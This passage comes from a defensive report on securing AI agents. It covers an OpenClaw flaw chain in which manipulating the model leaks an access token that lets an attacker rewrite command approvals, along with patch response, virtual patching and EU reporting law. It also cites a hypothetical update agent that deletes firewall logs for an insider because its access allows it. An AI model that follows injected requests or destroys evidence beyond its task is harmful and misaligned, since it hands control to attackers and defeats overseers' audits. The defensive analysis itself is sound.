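The combined miss rate is nearly five times the 0.6% expected from the averages. Two judges that run on the same model, or a harness and a sandbox that share a defect, could fail together in this way.

False blocks also accumulate. If three layers independently block 1%, 2% and 3% of harmless actions, together they block about 5.9%.

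These calculations count every successful attack as equally harmful, so they understate the value of narrow permissions, which also limit the damage from attacks that get through.

### Three OpenClaw flaws in one attack

Suwansathit and colleagues describe how an attacker could have combined three flaws in OpenClaw, each of moderate or high severity, to take full control of the computer running it. They count three advisories but cite two, which together cover three separate fixes.

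Two of the flaws came from the same mistake in different parts of the code. OpenClaw connected to a gateway address supplied in a request without checking it and sent its access token there, so an attacker who manipulated the model could obtain the token. The third flaw let anyone with the token change the list of commands that OpenClaw ran without approval. Each part of the code relied on an assumption that was reasonable by itself. One example was the assumption that an operator who may run commands may also edit the approvals.

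The developers fixed the three flaws separately, which broke this chain. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that separate fixes will not prevent the next chain, because no part of OpenClaw examined the whole route from the model's request to the final command. They propose a common check between the parts. Each request would carry a record of whether it came from the operator, the agent or another session, and the check would determine whether that source may request that exact command.

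A stolen token makes an attacker look like the operator, so a record of the source would not always be enough. The researchers also recommend a separate, better-protected route for changing approvals. One defect in a shared check could affect every request, so the check still needs an independent layer behind it, such as a sandbox or narrow credentials.

An operator who installed only patches for critical flaws would have left this whole chain open. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* warns that attackers can combine less severe flaws into a severe attack, and advises organisations to patch or mitigate flaws of every severity in internet-facing services. When advisories arrive as fast as OpenClaw's did, this is realistic only if most updates install automatically.

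### Responding to a newly disclosed flaw

Suppose an advisory reports that a malicious bug report can make the maintainer's harness send data to a stranger. A sensible response has five steps:

1. **Change the settings.** The maintainer stops the agent from starting automatically on new bug reports. This takes minutes and requires no detailed knowledge of the flaw.
2. **Withdraw permissions.** The maintainer revokes any token the agent does not need for its remaining work and replaces any that may have leaked.
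3. **Add a temporary blocking rule.** A network filter refuses every connection except those to the package registry. This takes longer because a rule that is too narrow misses attacks and one that is too broad stops useful work.
4. **Install the patch.** The maintainer updates the harness, then has the agent attempt something harmless but forbidden to confirm that the restriction works.
5. **Review the temporary measures.** The maintainer removes the rules that are no longer necessary and restores only the permissions that the agent turned out to need.

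The first three steps protect the project while someone writes or tests the patch. If a trustworthy patch is already available and easy to install, the maintainer should skip those steps and install it.

The benefit of the temporary measures depends on how quickly they start and how much they block. Suppose the patch takes five days, or 120 hours, and a rule that blocks 80% of attacks is in place after one hour. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the expected number of successful ones is the same as in about 25 hours without protection:

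1 + 0.2 × 119 ≈ 25 hours

An attacker who learns to avoid the rule will reduce this benefit, so the rule does not justify taking longer over the patch.

If somebody may already be exploiting the flaw, it makes sense to take the steps all at once. Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security summarises, recommend containing a misbehaving agent in four ways simultaneously: revoke its credentials and sessions, block outgoing traffic, disable its tools while preserving its state, and restrict its data while logging more. They also want automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when it crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person.

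Much of this has to be ready beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate asks boards to accept brief outages and the occasional bad patch in return for faster repairs. It also advises organisations to practise blocking network traffic and resetting every user's password.

### Virtual patching

Web security has long used temporary blocking rules, a practice called virtual patching. A web application firewall, a filter in front of a website, refuses requests that look like attempts to exploit a known flaw. The site's code stays the same, so an operator can get some protection even if the developer has not written a fix or has stopped supporting the program.

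The response to a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, showed the strengths and limits of this approach in December 2021. Firewall suppliers distributed blocking rules while many organisations were still working out which of their programs contained the library. The rules stopped many simple attacks, but attackers soon reworded their requests to avoid them. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, had also suggested a settings change for people who could not update, but it later withdrew this advice because some attacks still worked. Anyone who had relied on that change had to address the flaw again.

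Rules for agents have the same weakness if they identify attacks by their wording, as the denylists did. A temporary rule that blocks all connections to unapproved servers is more robust.

A rule can become a substitute for the patch. The update may break existing workflows and the rule seems to be working, so the operator keeps postponing the update. The flaw then becomes exploitable again if somebody removes the rule during unrelated work or an attacker finds another route. Nobody notices a forgotten rule until it fails, so it is hard to count how often this happens.

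An operator can reduce this risk by recording who owns each temporary rule, which advisory it addresses and when to review it. The rule should not expire automatically on the review date, since the patch might still be missing. When a service no longer receives updates, the Australian Signals Directorate treats extra controls as a stopgap until the organisation removes or replaces it.

### Who controls each defence

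No single party controls all four defences. This table shows the usual division for an agent that an organisation runs itself:

| Defence | Agent's developer | Deploying organisation | User | Outside supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Writes and releases fixes for the harness | Installs updates and checks versions | Restarts the program or updates a personal copy | Fixes its own plug-ins, libraries and tool servers |
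| Configuration policy | Chooses the defaults | Sets rules that users cannot override | Chooses personal settings and answers prompts | Provides example settings |
| Permission restriction | Makes the agent usable with narrow access | Issues accounts and tokens | Decides which personal accounts to connect | Offers narrow tokens and refuses other requests |
| Runtime enforcement | Builds in a sandbox or a place to attach checks | Chooses the checks and writes their rules | May approve exceptions | Sells and updates separate checks |

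Who operates each defence depends on the product. With a hosted agent, the vendor installs the patches, but the customer may be unable to add a sandbox or a kernel check. The maintainer in the running example is both the deploying organisation and the user, so nobody else will notice if a step is missing.

Problems often arise when one party has to finish another's work. For example, Google could make Gemini CLI apply its lists of allowed commands, but only operators could correct mistakes in those lists.

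The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides its advice between developers, vendors and operators. The agencies want organisations' policies to state who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

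Letting an agent do the patching creates a further problem with permissions. The agencies imagine an update agent that can write to every part of a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a security patch and also to "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence because its access allows it to. An account with narrower permissions could install approved updates without access to the logs.

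### Official and industry guidance

The agencies and the authors from AWS and SANS agree on most of the basic design. Both groups recommend a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, a policy check on each request or tool call, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* gives priority to fixed controls outside the agent, but adds that these supplement rather than replace ordinary security measures.

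The two groups disagree more about how far to trust agents today. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. AWS thinks the benefits clearly outweigh the risks in many fields. It would give an agent more autonomy for a particular kind of operation once the agent has a record of recommendations that match human decisions and turn out well.

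An agent's agreement with human reviewers is weak evidence of safety if the reviewers approve almost everything, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study did. AWS recognises that approval can become a reflex and recommends requiring it only for operations with serious consequences. An organisation that follows this advice should also insert known bad requests among real ones and measure how many its reviewers refuse.

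The guidance from AWS and SANS places more emphasis on speed. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring "attack surface minutes", which is how long a flaw remains exploitable before controls contain it. This is the exposure window, except that containment can end it as well as patching. They also recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning alarms, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running during the 30 days, so they need fixed limits from the start.

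The agencies list dozens of practices but do not estimate how much each would help. The list includes deny lists and filters for prompt injection, which attackers can often get around. An organisation with little time should start with narrow access and isolation, which work even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of the developer's role a legal duty for manufacturers of hardware and software on the EU market. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026.

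Manufacturers have to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in a product or when a severe incident, such as the introduction of malicious code, affects its security.

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
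| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

TechTarget explains that manufacturers need not report routine bugs or flaws that they patch before anyone exploits them. The reporting duty covers products already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, whereas the duty to handle flaws ends with the support period.

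From December 2027, manufacturers also have to:

- ship products with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws
- fix flaws "without delay" and provide security updates free of charge, separately from new features where technically feasible
- install security updates automatically by default where applicable, while letting users postpone them or opt out
- support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time

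The Act sets exact deadlines for reports but not for fixes. The period for filing the final report on an exploited flaw starts only when a fix or mitigation exists, so a delay in producing either one also delays the report. Separate security updates would help operators who avoid new versions because other changes might break their work. The option to postpone an update allows a short waiting period, like the one LiteLLM planned after the first attack on it.

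"Open-source software stewards", organisations that support the development of open-source products, have lighter duties. They must have a policy for handling flaws and, to the extent that they take part in development, report exploited ones. An organisation that only uses an agent has no duty under the Act to install updates, so the law can make patches available sooner but does not ensure that anyone installs them.

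### Runtime control first, or as a backstop?

Some people argue that runtime control should now come first. TechTarget's *Wake up to machine-speed AI threats*, an opinion article, argues that people cannot patch quickly enough to keep up with AI systems that find and exploit flaws on their own. It recommends that the model only propose changes and that a separate program check them before carrying them out. In a discussion reported by Orca Security, Brian Gatta of the security company Zscaler argues that faster detection will always lose to automated attackers, and that organisations should remove the routes attackers could use.

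Others regard runtime control as a backstop. NHIMG's *What do security teams get wrong about AI runtime protection?* argues that a check needs information about which data is sensitive, what use the organisation has approved and who is making the request. Without that, it either blocks too much or lets dangerous actions through as exceptions. NHIMG also warns that a check added after deployment often has to compensate for excessive access the agent already has.

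Each position suits the business of the organisation that holds it. AWS sells a gateway and a policy engine for agents. Its *Agentic security*, which introduces AWS's chapter in a SANS Institute e-book, also promotes its threat detection products. The e-book's other contributors include employees of Google Cloud and Microsoft. Zscaler sells controls on network access. NHIMG specialises in managing the identities of software and AI agents, which it says should come before runtime checks. These interests are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but the arguments may still be right.

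The case for runtime control is strongest with flaws that nobody has reported yet, because a network filter already in place could stop some attacks on them before a patch exists. The filter could also stop an agent that misuses a valid permission, since that leaves nothing to patch.

Patching remains just as important when attackers are fast. If people install patches too slowly, an operator can automate the updates. A runtime check also needs patches, as the flaws in Claude Code's sandbox showed, and an unpatched harness gives an attacker more chances to bypass the check.

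NHIMG is right that a check depends on good information, but some checks need very little. The maintainer can limit a sandbox to one folder and two network addresses without classifying every piece of data or identifying every user. The objection applies much more to a check on whether a particular email or payment is appropriate.

Gatta's proposal to remove attackers' routes is partly an argument for narrower permissions, so the two positions overlap more than they appear to. They also apply at different times. During an attack, a runtime check may be the only defence that can act within seconds. When setting up an agent, the operator should restrict its permissions first, because the check then has fewer dangerous actions to recognise and each miss does less damage.
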